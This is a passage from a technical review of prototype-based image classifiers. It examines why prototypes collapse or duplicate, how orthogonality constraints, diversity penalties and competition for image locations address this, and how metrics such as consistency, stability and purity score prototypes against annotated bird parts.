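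However, the published count is for the student's prototypes, because the teacher's were unavailable. The student's prototypes were trained jointly with the encoder and didn't collapse, so joint training alone isn't enough to cause collapse. The source of the targets may matter more. Merging prototypes would do little to lower the loss of a student trained to predict thousands of distinct clusters, whereas in DINO the targets can collapse along with the student's predictions.

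CAPI also works only with patches, which may help keep its prototypes distinct. DINOv2 trains its patch prototypes jointly, yet 84% of them remain distinct, compared with 2% of its whole-image prototypes.

### Training the prototypes separately

A stronger test is to change the update rule within the same method. The researchers behind *Why Prototypes Collapse* did this by replacing the prototypes of CARP and DINO with the means of an online Gaussian mixture, which they update after every batch:

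1. The teacher encodes the images, and each Gaussian takes a share of each encoding according to how well it fits.
2. Running totals of these shares give each Gaussian a new weight, mean and spread.
3. The encoder takes its own training step while the prototypes stay fixed.

The encoder's loss therefore never moves a prototype. With 65,536 Gaussians, most receive almost no data from any one batch, so the researchers made the influence of earlier data fade more slowly for little-used Gaussians. Without this adjustment, training failed and ImageNet accuracy was 0.1%.

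With separate updates, all of CARP's prototypes remained distinct, even when the test for distinctness required an angle of at least 60 degrees between them. At that threshold, only about 38% of CAPI's prototypes were distinct.

But a distinct prototype isn't necessarily useful. A Gaussian that receives little data hardly moves, and two random directions in CARP's 256-dimensional latent space are almost always more than 60 degrees apart. An unused prototype could therefore stay near its random starting point and still count as distinct.

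The effect on accuracy was mixed:

| Method and test | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|
| CARP, ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| CARP, ImageNet, linear classifier | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| CARP, iNaturalist 2018, linear classifier | 45.9% | 48.9% |
| DINO, iNaturalist 2018, linear classifier | 45.3% | 36.2% |

The nearest-neighbour test labels an image by the training images closest to it in the latent space. The linear test trains a simple classifier on the encoder's output. DINO lost nine points on iNaturalist 2018, where many species have few photographs. CARP gained most on this dataset, and the gain extended to the rarest species.

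In a shorter ImageNet run, separation lowered DINO's nearest-neighbour accuracy from 68.9% to 27.8%. Accuracy rose back to 68.7% after the researchers changed how DINO balances its assignments, adjusted its temperature and reduced the number of prototypes from 65,536 to 2,048.

Separate updates can keep training from rewarding merged prototypes, but they can't by themselves make identical prototypes different. Two Gaussians with the same mean and spread split every encoding in the same proportion, so they compute the same new mean. The paper's proof that separate training avoids collapse assumes that the prototypes have different assignments.

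The prototypes also need their own objective, one that spreads them over the data. A Gaussian mixture's objective does this because the mixture has to fit all the data. ProtoTEx also updates its prototypes separately from the encoder, but it uses only R₁ to do so, and many of its prototypes shared the same nearest sentences until Das and colleagues normalised the distances.

### Whether soft penalties always lose

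Jia and colleagues say that the classification error "systematically" overpowers soft penalties, which discourage similar prototypes without forbidding them. They cite earlier work for this and don't test it themselves. Measurements of the KoLeo penalty, which pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour, contradict the general claim.

Govindarajan and colleagues trained iBOT on ImageNet for 100 epochs with 8,192 prototypes and different penalty weights:

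| Weight of KoLeo | Distinct prototypes | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,045 | 72.39% |
| 0.02 | 4,693 | 72.56% |
| 0.1 | 8,192 | 72.62% |
| 0.5 | 8,192 | 72.64% |

On iNaturalist 2018, applying KoLeo to the prototypes with a weight of 0.1 raised the number of distinct prototypes from 1,804 to 7,895. Applying it to the image encodings instead left the number almost unchanged, at 1,843, so spreading out the encodings does not automatically spread out the prototypes.

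KoLeo works partly because its push between two prototypes grows as 1/r as the distance r between them shrinks. If KoLeo's weight is λ and the rest of the loss pulls the two together with a constant strength g, the forces balance at a distance proportional to λ/g. A small weight leaves the prototypes close together, but a limited pull can't make them coincide. The inverse-log penalty doesn't prevent them from coinciding, because its push weakens at close range.

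These encoders are trained without class labels, so the KoLeo results don't directly test Jia and colleagues' claim about classifiers. ProSeNet is a closer test because it learns from labelled reviews. Adding a margin penalty with a small weight was enough to reduce duplication in ProSeNet.

Some penalties may not conflict with the classification error. In *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning*, Nguyen-Lam, Pham and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of preventing redundancy among vectors that represent objects in a scene. One penalises low variance, which opposes neural collapse and so raises the classification error. The other penalises correlations between the dimensions of the vectors, which a rotation of the latent space can remove without changing the classification error. Their vectors aren't prototypes, but the comparison shows that whether a penalty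 conflicts with the classification error depends on what it measures.

The weight still needs tuning for each method. *Why Prototypes Collapse* reports that KoLeo with a weight of 0.1 raised DINO's accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 from 45.3% to 49.0% but lowered CARP's from 45.9% to 45.3%. The researchers suspect that this weight, chosen for methods with more severe collapse, was too high for CARP.

### More prototypes than useful parts

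Some duplicates may occur simply because a class is given more prototypes than it has useful features. Photographs of a night sky show little except darkness and a few lights, which may be why the Night Sky class had the most duplicates in Vasu and colleagues' Mars network. Birds have more visible parts, but only some of them help distinguish one species from another.

In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of prototypes per class in a network that assigns them fixed, perpendicular directions. The prototypes generally responded to meaningful parts when there were one, three or five per class, but with ten, a few responded to uninformative areas or the background. The researchers suggest that each class has only a limited number of distinctive regions, though they base this on example images.

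Results from Jia and colleagues' network support the same conclusion. The network starts with ten prototypes per class and can switch off unneeded ones. Most CUB images activated only three prototypes, and most car images activated four. These numbers also depend on the strength of the term that switches prototypes off, so they aren't a direct count of useful parts.

If prototypes end up alike because there are more of them than distinct patterns in the data, using fewer would be better than adding a diversity penalty, which may replace the duplicates with patches of background. But an excess of prototypes can't explain every case. Without the KoLeo diversity penalty, iBOT kept only 1,804 distinct prototypes on iNaturalist 2018, far fewer than the dataset's 8,142 species. With KoLeo, the accuracy of a linear classifier rose from 50.1% to 51.1%.

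Prototypes can also look alike to a user even when their vectors are completely different. Carretero and colleagues tested a version of OPAL in which several prototypes could respond strongly to the same location. The five prototypes for each species were perpendicular to one another, but on average they responded most strongly at only about two different locations in a CUB photograph.

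## Building separation into the network

A network can separate prototypes in the latent space, by making their vectors differ, or in the image, by making them respond to different regions. The first does not guarantee the second, so perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same region. The diversity penalties described so far act on the vectors, and their effect depends on their weight relative to the rest of the loss. Several later networks build separation into their structure instead.

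### Orthogonality as a penalty

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, describe TesNet, a network modelled on ProtoPNet that encourages the ten prototypes of each class to be perpendicular. It scores a patch by its dot product with a prototype instead of its distance. The orthogonality penalty is

L_orth = Σ_c ‖B_c B_cᵀ − I‖²

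The rows of the matrix B_c are the prototypes of class c, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of B_c B_cᵀ is the dot product of two prototypes. TesNet rescales every prototype to length 1 after each training step, so the penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between different prototypes. It is zero only when all the prototypes of a class are perpendicular.

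This is a cosine penalty with a power of 2, so it shares that family's weakness of pushing less as two prototypes become nearly identical. Wang and colleagues also give it a small weight, 10⁻⁴. If all ten prototypes of one class coincided, the loss would rise by only 0.009. If this happened in all 200 bird classes, the loss would rise by 1.8, whereas guessing at random among 200 species gives a classification loss of 5.3.

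The ten prototypes of a class span a ten-dimensional subspace, and a second term pushes the subspaces of different classes apart. These subspaces can't all be perpendicular, because TesNet's latent space has only 64 dimensions for most encoders and 128 for the VGG encoders. At most six or twelve classes can be mutually perpendicular, so most pairs of the 200 species have to share some directions.

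Separating classes improved accuracy more than separating prototypes within a class. On CUB, the orthogonality penalty raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points for five of six encoders and lowered it by 1.3 points for the sixth, ResNet-152. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, it lowered accuracy for three of the six. The subspace term raised accuracy for every encoder on both datasets, by up to 2.4 points.

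Wang and colleagues plotted the cosines between prototypes to check whether they had become more diverse. ProtoPNet's prototypes were correlated, while TesNet's were nearly uncorrelated even without the orthogonality penalty, and adding the penalty reduced the correlation further. Some other difference between the networks, perhaps the use of dot products, must therefore explain much of the contrast. In the paper's one visual comparison, which uses a photograph of a European goldfinch, ProtoPNet's three most influential prototypes all show wings, while TesNet's show a wing, a head and brown feathers.

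*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) extends the penalty to the parts of a prototype. Each prototype consists of four or nine small patches that can shift relative to one another to follow a bird's pose. Donnelly and colleagues observed that the patches within a prototype often duplicated each other, so they apply the penalty to every pair of patches in a class. A class with ten prototypes of four patches each has 40 patches.

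The penalty made little difference to accuracy. Their network reached 86.4% on uncropped CUB photographs with or without it. Without a margin term that separates the classes, adding the penalty lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 85.2%. They did not measure whether the penalty reduced duplication. All prototypes share the same shifts at a given location, so two prototypes centred on the same spot also place their patches in the same positions, which works against diversity in the image.

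Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, report that such penalties, including TesNet's, often fail to make the prototypes show different things. In their example, three of the four most active prototypes respond to overlapping regions near a bird's wing, and none of the four covers the legs or tail.

### Orthogonality as a hard constraint

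AMP, the network of Jia and colleagues, makes parallel prototypes impossible. The ten prototypes of each class are the columns of a matrix U that must always satisfy UᵀU = I, so they form an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1.

An ordinary training step would break this condition, so AMP first removes the part of the gradient that would do so. After taking the step, it applies a QR decomposition, which turns the result back into an orthonormal basis. The classification error can rotate a class's prototypes as a group, but no matter how large it is, it can't make two of them coincide.

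AMP scores a patch vector f by its "energy" in the directions of a class:

energy(f) = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · f)²

Here uₖ is the k-th prototype and σₖ is a learned weight that is never negative. These weights let a class use fewer than ten directions. At each training step, AMP updates them as

σₖ ← max(σₖ − ηg − ηλ, 0)

where η is the step size, g is the derivative of the classification error with respect to σₖ, and λ is 0.0001. Every weight thus loses a small fixed amount per step. A direction survives only if the classification error pushes its weight up by at least as much, and otherwise the weight reaches exactly zero and the direction drops out of the score. Ordinary gradient descent would leave many weights small but not zero, and the explanation would then include many faint contributions.

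### Why a rotated basis can give the same score

The orthonormal basis keeps the prototypes at right angles, but it doesn't determine what each one means. Suppose a class has two equally weighted directions, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), and a patch has the vector f = (3, 4). The directions contribute 9 and 16, for a total energy of 25. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes their contributions to 24.5 and 0.5. The total energy and the class score stay the same, but the explanation now has one dominant contribution instead of two substantial ones.

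This holds for every patch at once, because the energy depends only on UUᵀ when the weights are equal, and (UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ for any rotation Q. Unequal weights remove part of the ambiguity. If σ₁ is 2 and σ₂ is 1 in the example, the energy is 34 in the original basis and 49.5 in the rotated one. Directions with equal weights can still be rotated among themselves without changing the energy.

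The ambiguity is weaker for a whole image, because AMP takes the best patch separately for each direction before summing. Suppose an image has a head patch at (1, 0) and a wing patch at (0, 1). With the original basis, one direction matches the head and the other matches the wing, for a score of 2. With the rotated basis, each direction gets only 0.5 from its best patch, for a score of 1. Training therefore somewhat favors directions that line up with different parts. But if one patch is much stronger than all the others, every direction has its best match there and rotation again leaves the score unchanged, so the constraint does the least to determine what each prototype means.

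### Penalising overlap in the image

Orthogonality doesn't prevent one patch from attracting several prototypes. If an image has patches at (3, 4), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the patch at (3, 4) has the highest energy in both of the original directions. AMP therefore adds two penalties that act on the image. For each active direction, it converts the energies at all locations into a heatmap whose values add up to 1. The overlap penalty is the average cosine similarity between the heatmaps of a class:

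L_overlap = average over pairs of ⟨Pₖ, Pⱼ⟩ / (‖Pₖ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖)

It is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for heatmaps concentrated in different places. Two heatmaps spread evenly over the whole image also score 1, so the penalty works best when each heatmap is compact. The other penalty encourages compactness by lowering each heatmap's entropy, a measure of how widely its values are spread.

*LPD* (2025), which segments tissue types in microscope images, penalises overlap in a similar way. It treats each prototype's activations as a probability distribution over the region assigned to a class, then measures the divergence between each pair of distributions. The penalty is largest when the two match and decays exponentially as they diverge.

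Jia and colleagues removed AMP's components one at a time:

| Version of AMP | Accuracy on CUB | Consistency on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4% | 76.8 |
| Without the orthonormal constraint | 85.2% | 65.0 |
| Without the learned weights | 87.9% | 75.8 |
| Without the entropy penalty | 87.0% | 73.2 |
| Without the overlap penalty | 88.1% | 74.6 |

The orthonormal constraint matters most for both accuracy and consistency. The overlap penalty adds 0.3 points of accuracy and 2.2 points of consistency, close to the reported spread of the complete network's results (0.3 and 1.8). Neither measure detects duplicate prototypes, and Jia and colleagues' only direct test of whether AMP's prototypes occupy different parts of the image is a study in which people rated the explanations.

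### Competition for places in the image

OPAL, the network of Carretero and colleagues, separates prototypes in both ways. It fixes their directions before training and makes them compete for each location. With five prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB, it classifies an image as follows:

1. The encoder produces a seven-by-seven grid of patch vectors. A learned layer converts each vector into 1,000 channel values, one for each prototype.
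2. At each location, a softmax across the channels turns these values into shares that add up to 1.
3. Max pooling keeps the highest share of each channel and records its location.
4. The network rescales the 1,000 pooled values to a vector of length 1 and chooses the class with the nearest anchor.

Each prototype is an axis of this 1,000-dimensional space, a vector with a 1 in its own channel and 0 everywhere else. The anchor of a class has 1/√5 in each of its five channels and 0 elsewhere. Prototypes and anchors stay fixed, so training adapts only the encoder and the layer after it. OPAL's only loss term is the classification error.

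This choice of prototypes removes the rotation problem. The pooled values can't be negative, so Carretero and colleagues require the same of the prototypes. Two vectors without negative entries are perpendicular only if no channel is positive in both. A set of 1,000 mutually perpendicular vectors of this kind in 1,000 dimensions must therefore lie along the axes, and only the order of the channels can vary.

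Even with fixed axes, what each prototype detects depends on the learned layer, which computes each channel as the dot product of the patch vector with that channel's own weights. If two channels have the same weights, they respond equally to every patch, even though their prototypes are perpendicular.

The anchor prevents one kind of redundancy, in which only one of the class's five channels responds. For a fixed total response within the class, similarity to the anchor is √5 times higher when all five channels respond equally than when only one does. But the anchor doesn't depend on location, so five channels that respond to the same patch match it as well as five that respond to different patches.

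With competition, five channels that share one location equally can each reach at most 0.2, while five that peak at different locations can each reach 1. Because the network rescales the pooled values, five channels at 0.2 would still match the anchor perfectly if every other channel were at zero. But if another part of the image activates a wrong channel at 0.1, the distance to the correct anchor is 0.22 when the five channels share a location and only 0.04 when each has its own. Competition therefore makes a shared location more sensitive to wrong activations elsewhere in the image, but it doesn't forbid sharing, as Carretero and colleagues suggest.

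To measure the effect, they define a spatial collapse score for each test image:

collapse = 1 − (number of different peak locations − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

The score uses only the prototypes of the image's own class. With five prototypes, it is 0 if all peak in different grid cells, 0.75 if they peak in two, and 1 if they all peak in the same one. Carretero and colleagues compared the complete network with a version that has the same perpendicular prototypes but no softmax across channels:

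| Dataset | Collapse without competition | Collapse with competition | Accuracy without competition | Accuracy with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 77.3% | 1.7% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 78.7% | 1.4% | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 93.2% | 1.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Stanford Dogs | 93.6% | 4.9% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Oxford Flowers | 72.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 96.1% |

Prototypes that point in different directions in the latent space can therefore still peak in the same place in the image. This overlap doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. On cats and dogs, the version whose five prototypes nearly always peaked in the same one or two cells was slightly more accurate than the complete network.

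This result undermines the common practice of testing for collapse by measuring the cosines between prototypes. *Beyond Shortcut Learning* (2026), a study of face forgery detection, reports average cosines below 0.0005 in absolute value between its 128 prototypes and cites this as confirmation that its orthogonality constraint prevents collapse. OPAL's prototypes have cosines of exactly zero with or without competition.

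Both versions in the experiment have perpendicular prototypes, so the results don't show whether competition alone would keep the prototypes apart. The fixed prototypes do improve accuracy, though, raising it on CUB from 77.1% to 82.0% with max pooling but no competition. The experiment applies most directly to OPAL, whose prototypes are perpendicular only after the learned layer. TesNet and AMP compare prototypes directly with the patch vectors, so two perpendicular prototypes can't have the same weights. One strong patch can still attract both, but neither paper reports how often this happens.

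A low collapse score is also only weak evidence that prototypes are diverse. Each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and two prototypes in neighbouring cells count as fully separate even if both show the same wing. Zhu and colleagues use a stricter measure, the distinctiveness score. They draw a box of fixed size around each prototype's peak and subtract the average overlap between the boxes from 1, so neighbouring peaks lower the score. They separately measure how well the prototypes cover the object, because prototypes scattered over the background would also count as distinct.

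Competition and max pooling seem to help prototypes keep a stable meaning. When Carretero and colleagues removed both, accuracy on CUB dropped only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3. These consistency scores aren't comparable with AMP's, since Carretero and colleagues list 28.3 for ProtoPNet while Jia and colleagues list 56.0.

### One attention head per prototype

Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, give each prototype of a class its own view of the image. Their network, DAPL, places an attention layer between the encoder and the prototypes. The layer updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. Its ten heads do this in parallel with different learned weights, producing ten versions of the grid of patch vectors. The network compares each of a class's ten prototypes with the output of a different head.

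Lin and Wright present DAPL as enforcing diversity "through architectural constraints rather than explicit regularization". Yet their appendix acknowledges that separate heads don't guarantee distinct prototypes. If wings are the easiest way to recognise a bird, several heads can learn to detect wings. They therefore add a contrastive penalty:

L_contrast = Σ max(0, m − s_own + s_other)

For each head, s_own is the similarity between its output and one of its own prototypes, s_other is the similarity between the same output and a prototype of another head, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero when every head's output is more similar to that head's prototypes than to other heads' prototypes by at least m.

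This penalty also separates vectors rather than image locations. Two heads can both respond to the wing but encode it as different vectors. Each then matches its own prototype and not the other's, so the penalty is zero even though the user sees two prototypes that both show the wing.

To score the results, Lin and Wright use the body parts marked in CUB. A prototype counts as matching a part if its highlighted region covers more than 20% of that part. Their coverage score, which is unrelated to the coverage term R₂, combines two fractions:

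coverage = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the fraction of prototypes that match at least one part, and R is the fraction of parts matched by at least one prototype. The diversity score is

diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2

Redundancy is the average overlap between the highlighted regions of prototypes that match the same part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, applied to the number of prototypes per part. It is 0 if every part has the same number and approaches 1 if a single part has them all.

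The comparison includes PixPNet (from *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*) and a version of DAPL trained with masks that separate the bird from the background.

| Network | Accuracy on CUB | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with masks | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

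More than half of the gain in diversity comes from the masks. Diversity rises by 0.125 from ProtoPNet to DAPL and by another 0.150 when the masks are added, while coverage rises by 0.146 in the first step and only 0.007 in the second. The masks are extra annotations that the other networks didn't receive. They are used to penalise activation on the background, restrict projection to patches that mostly show the bird, and guide the removal of prototypes. A ProtoPNet trained with the same masks would show how much DAPL's heads contribute to the final scores.

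The contrastive penalty also accounts for part of the improvement. Coverage was 0.600 at the best penalty weight of 0.5, but 0.523 at a weight of 0.01 and between 0.434 and 0.579 at weights of 1 or more. The separate heads may therefore help on their own, but DAPL still needs a well-tuned penalty.

The masks did not help on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated face videos. In the results table, coverage falls from 0.567 to 0.478 with masks, and diversity falls from 0.378 to 0.318, close to ProtoPNet's 0.312. But the paper's text gives the diversity with masks as 0.442.

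Both scores can also be high for poor prototypes. If ten identical prototypes each highlighted the whole image, every prototype would match every part, so coverage would be a perfect 1. Redundancy would be 1 and imbalance 0, giving a diversity of 0.5, higher than that of any network in the comparison. Lin and Wright keep only activations above a threshold, which may rule out this extreme case, but large, diffuse regions could still raise the scores. Diversity also excludes prototypes that match no part, so duplicates on the background don't lower it. This may explain why PixPNet has the highest diversity but the lowest coverage.

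### What happens to representativeness

Keeping prototypes apart can move them away from the data. If the head and wing patches of a species point in directions 60 degrees apart, two perpendicular prototypes can't match both, and the best compromise leaves each prototype 15 degrees from its patch. With ten kinds of patch, all 60 degrees from one another, that angle grows to about 29 degrees. The encoder can remove this mismatch by learning to make the patch directions perpendicular, but it isn't guaranteed to.

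TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet use projection to tie their prototypes back to real data. TesNet replaces each prototype with the patch of the same class that has the largest dot product with it. The new prototypes are perpendicular only if the chosen patches happen to be. Deformable ProtoPNet moves all the patches of a prototype onto a single training image, but it also allows positions between the cells of the grid, where the new vectors are blends of neighbouring encodings and don't exactly equal the encoding of any one patch. DAPL also keeps projection, which breaks no constraint because DAPL doesn't require perpendicular vectors.

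AMP can't project its prototypes without giving up the orthonormal basis. After training, it shows the user the same-class patch with the highest energy in each direction, but leaves the direction unchanged. That patch may not be a close match, because energy increases with the length of the patch vector. Energy also squares the dot product, so a patch that points the opposite way scores as highly as one that points the same way. Jia and colleagues don't report the angle between each direction and its displayed patch, which would show how representative the prototypes are.

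In OPAL, a patch matches a prototype exactly if that prototype's channel takes the entire share at its location. The peak shares would therefore measure how representative the prototypes are, but Carretero and colleagues don't publish them. The loss doesn't require a peak share near 1, because the network rescales the pooled values before comparing them with the anchor.

The anchor acts somewhat like a coverage term, since it pulls every training image towards all five prototypes of its class. This can be too strict when a part isn't visible. If a bird's tail is hidden and the tail channel stays at zero, the image remains 0.46 from its anchor even when the other four channels match perfectly. Training can then reduce that distance by making the tail channel respond to something else in the photograph.

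Zhu and colleagues keep prototypes tied to the data by calculating them from it. They start with a frozen encoder from the DINO family, remove the background patches, and divide each class's remaining patches about equally among its prototypes, assigning each patch to only one. Each prototype is a running average of its patches. In a second stage, the prototypes stay fixed while newly added layers of the encoder learn to move each patch closer to its own prototype and further from the class's other prototypes.

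The averages may not match any single patch, so Zhu and colleagues display the nearest training patches, as with other cluster centres. Giving each prototype an equal share of the patches can also produce duplicates. If a class has five prototypes and wings make up 60% of its patches, at least three prototypes must take wing patches, and these will differ only as much as the wing patches do.

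## Scoring prototypes against annotated object parts

Even a prototype that differs from all the others in its class can be hard to interpret if it lands on the head in one photograph and on a leg in the next. Researchers check for this with the body parts marked in the CUB dataset. The two most common scores are consistency, which measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part across photographs, and stability, which measures whether it stays in place when researchers add noise to a photograph.

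### Consistency and stability step by step

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced both scores. To calculate consistency, they process each prototype as follows:

1. Enlarge its grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and find the peak.
2. Centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the box covers about 10% of the image.
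3. List which of the 15 labelled parts lie inside the box.
4. Repeat this for all test photographs of the prototype's species, about 30 in CUB, and calculate how often each part was in the box.
5. Count the prototype as consistent if the most frequent part was in the box in at least 80% of the photographs.

The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass. To measure stability, Huang and colleagues add random noise to each photograph and make the list of parts again. The stability score is the percentage of photographs in which the list stays exactly the same, averaged over all prototypes.

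Here is an invented example with one prototype and ten photographs:

| Photograph | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beak, forehead, left eye | Same |
| 2 | Beak, forehead | Same |
| 3 | Beak, forehead, right eye | Beak, forehead |
| 4 | Beak, crown, forehead | Same |
| 5 | Beak, forehead, left eye | Same |
| 6 | Beak, throat | Same |
| 7 | Beak, forehead, left eye | Breast |
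| 8 | Beak, right eye | Same |
| 9 | Left wing | Same |
| 10 | None | Same |

The beak is in the box in eight of the ten photographs, which is just enough for the prototype to count as consistent. Its stability is 80%, because the list of labelled parts in the box changes in photographs 3 and 7. In photograph 3, the box still contains the beak, but losing the right eye is enough to count as a change. Photograph 10 counts as stable even though the box contains no labelled part, so a prototype that always responded to empty sky would have perfect stability.

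The threshold can exaggerate small differences. A network has a consistency of 0 if every prototype reaches 79%, but 100 if every prototype reaches 80%. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* calls both the threshold and the box size arbitrary, and recommends averaging the percentages without a threshold.

The choice of labelled parts also matters. CUB labels the left and right wings separately, as it does the eyes and legs. If a prototype always lands on the visible wing, and half the birds show their left side, each wing is in the box only about half the time. The prototype then falls short of 80% unless the box also contains another part, such as the back. The tail can't reach 80% either if it is hidden in more than a fifth of the photographs. The head is much easier because the beak, forehead, crown and eyes are close together, so one box can contain several of them.

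### Scores on the bird photographs

Huang and colleagues scored ProtoPNet with five encoders and found consistency between 15.1% and 31.6%, so at least two-thirds of its prototypes failed the test with each encoder. Their conclusion that most of these prototypes are not interpretable is too strong, because a prototype can fail by narrowly missing the threshold or by landing on the left wing in some photographs and the right wing in others. But some failures are clear. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo landed variously on the wing, belly and feet, and no part was in its box in more than a third of the photographs, whereas another prototype for the same species landed on the head in 97% of them.

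TesNet, which encourages perpendicular prototypes, scored between 46.8 and 63.1, while Huang and colleagues' network scored between 56.5 and 72.0. Much of the improvement came from changing the final layer so that each prototype counts only towards its own species. ProtoPNet's training, by contrast, discourages a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing from matching the field sparrow's nearly identical wing. With ResNet-34, the change to the final layer raised consistency from 52.9 to 67.5 and the average number of similar prototypes in other species from 3.9 to 8.5 per prototype. Pushing different species' prototypes apart may therefore make it harder for each one to match a single part consistently.

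### Purity

Nauta and colleagues used a related score, purity, to evaluate PIP-Net. Elhadri and colleagues define purity as the fraction of a prototype's image patches that overlap with the same labelled part. If nine out of ten patches contain an eye, purity is 0.9. Purity needs no passing threshold, and the patches can come from any class, which suits networks like PIP-Net whose classes share prototypes.

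Schlinge and colleagues point out that the original purity score uses only the ten training images nearest to each prototype. A prototype can therefore match the same object part in those ten images but match other parts in images where the match is weaker, and these weaker matches also affect classifications. When they measured part consistency over the test set, PIP-Net did notably worse than its published purity would suggest. The two scores also use different formulas, so the choice of images may not explain the whole difference.

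### A broader set of measures

Schlinge and colleagues' comparison of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net uses 22 measures, 13 of them new to prototype networks. To match what a user would see, the measures of prototype quality cover only the five most active prototypes in each image. One group tests whether the highlighted region is the one that the network used. The others cover four properties:

| Property | Main measures |
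|---|---|
| Robustness to image quality | Changes in a prototype's peak location, similarity and rank after small changes in brightness, contrast, colour, noise, compression and blur |
| Differences between prototypes | Distance between their peaks in an image, angles between their vectors, and how each prototype's similarity varies over the test set |
| Focus on the object | Overlap with the object and the background, and part consistency |
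| Size of the explanation | Number of prototypes in use, number active in one image, share of zero weights, and ratio of negative to positive weights |

Some of these measures can give misleading results. For example, Schlinge and colleagues sort each prototype's similarities into ten bins and calculate their entropy, treating a low value as a sign that the prototype distinguishes between images. But if a prototype is equally similar to every image, all its similarities fall in one bin, so it has the lowest possible entropy even though it doesn't distinguish between images at all.

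Their version of consistency is also hard to interpret. It averages the frequencies of the parts instead of taking the highest one, and the published formula doesn't specify whether to average over all 15 parts or only those that were ever in the box. In the ten-photograph example, the frequencies add up to 2.2, which gives 0.15 with the first average and 0.31 with the second. A prototype whose box always contains the beak and nothing else scores lower than that with the first average (0.07) but higher with the second (1).

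All three networks had low consistency by this measure, though PIP-Net scored slightly higher than the others. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the prototypes tend to capture several parts instead of one. That conclusion doesn't follow if the average covers all 15 parts, because even a perfect single-part prototype would score low.

### Results on four datasets

Besides CUB and Stanford Cars, the comparison includes two sets of animal photographs, NICO and AWA2. The NICO task is to recognise ten kinds of animal in test photographs whose backgrounds differ from those in the training photographs. The AWA2 task is to identify which of 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, an animal has.

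| Dataset | Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| | Active prototypes per image | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Stanford Cars | Accuracy | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| | Active prototypes per image | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
| NICO | Accuracy | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| | Active prototypes per image | 16 | 3 | 71 |
| AWA2 | Accuracy | 43.9% | 46.3% | 62.4% |
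| | Active prototypes per image | 184 | 88 | 70 |

The low accuracies on AWA2 are probably the percentage of images for which every attribute is right. The F1 scores, which give credit for individual attributes, are much higher, at 91.7% for ProtoPNet, 92.0% for ProtoPool and 94.5% for PIP-Net.

PIP-Net was the most accurate network on every dataset, and Schlinge and colleagues judge it the most interpretable. It was also the most robust to changes in image quality, and its prototypes peaked in clearly different places. Its design favours both results, because it trains on altered versions of each image and makes its prototypes compete for each location. But its explanations aren't always the shortest. On NICO, an image activated about 71 prototypes in PIP-Net and about three in ProtoPool.

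ProtoPool's results depended more on the dataset. On NICO and AWA2, it was more robust than ProtoPNet to changes in image quality and relied much less on negative weights, which lower a class's score when a prototype is present. On AWA2, ProtoPNet had 95 negative weights for every 100 positive ones, and ProtoPool had 24. On CUB, ProtoPool had more, with 54 to ProtoPNet's 25. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that bird species share parts in more complex ways than cars do, which would make it harder to learn useful shared prototypes for CUB.

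The measures of object focus, including part consistency, are available only for CUB because the other datasets lack the necessary labels. ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped the background least, although PIP-Net was more accurate. The average highlighted region covered about a tenth of the bird.

### Whether accuracy and prototype quality rise together

Huang and colleagues report that consistency and stability correlate strongly with accuracy. For a given encoder, the more accurate prototype networks generally scored higher on both. In ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes were easier to classify, and consistency rose during training.

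These correlations don't show that better prototypes make a network more accurate. A species usually photographed in the same pose may be easier both to classify and to match part by part. Training also improves many things at once, so two measures can rise without one causing the other.

Changing the encoder can raise accuracy without raising consistency. ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, had an accuracy of 71.2% with ResNet-152 and 82.2% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, but its consistency was 16.4 with both. The same change raised ProtoPool's accuracy from 81.5% to 85.5%, while its consistency fell from 35.7 to 34.6 and its stability from 58.4 to 45.8. Among the five encoders used for ProtoPNet, the two with the lowest accuracy had the highest consistency.

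High accuracy is weak evidence that a network's prototypes are consistent or stable. Removing both competition and max pooling from OPAL barely changed its accuracy but lowered consistency, and Carretero and colleagues found that stability also fell, by 10.8 points.

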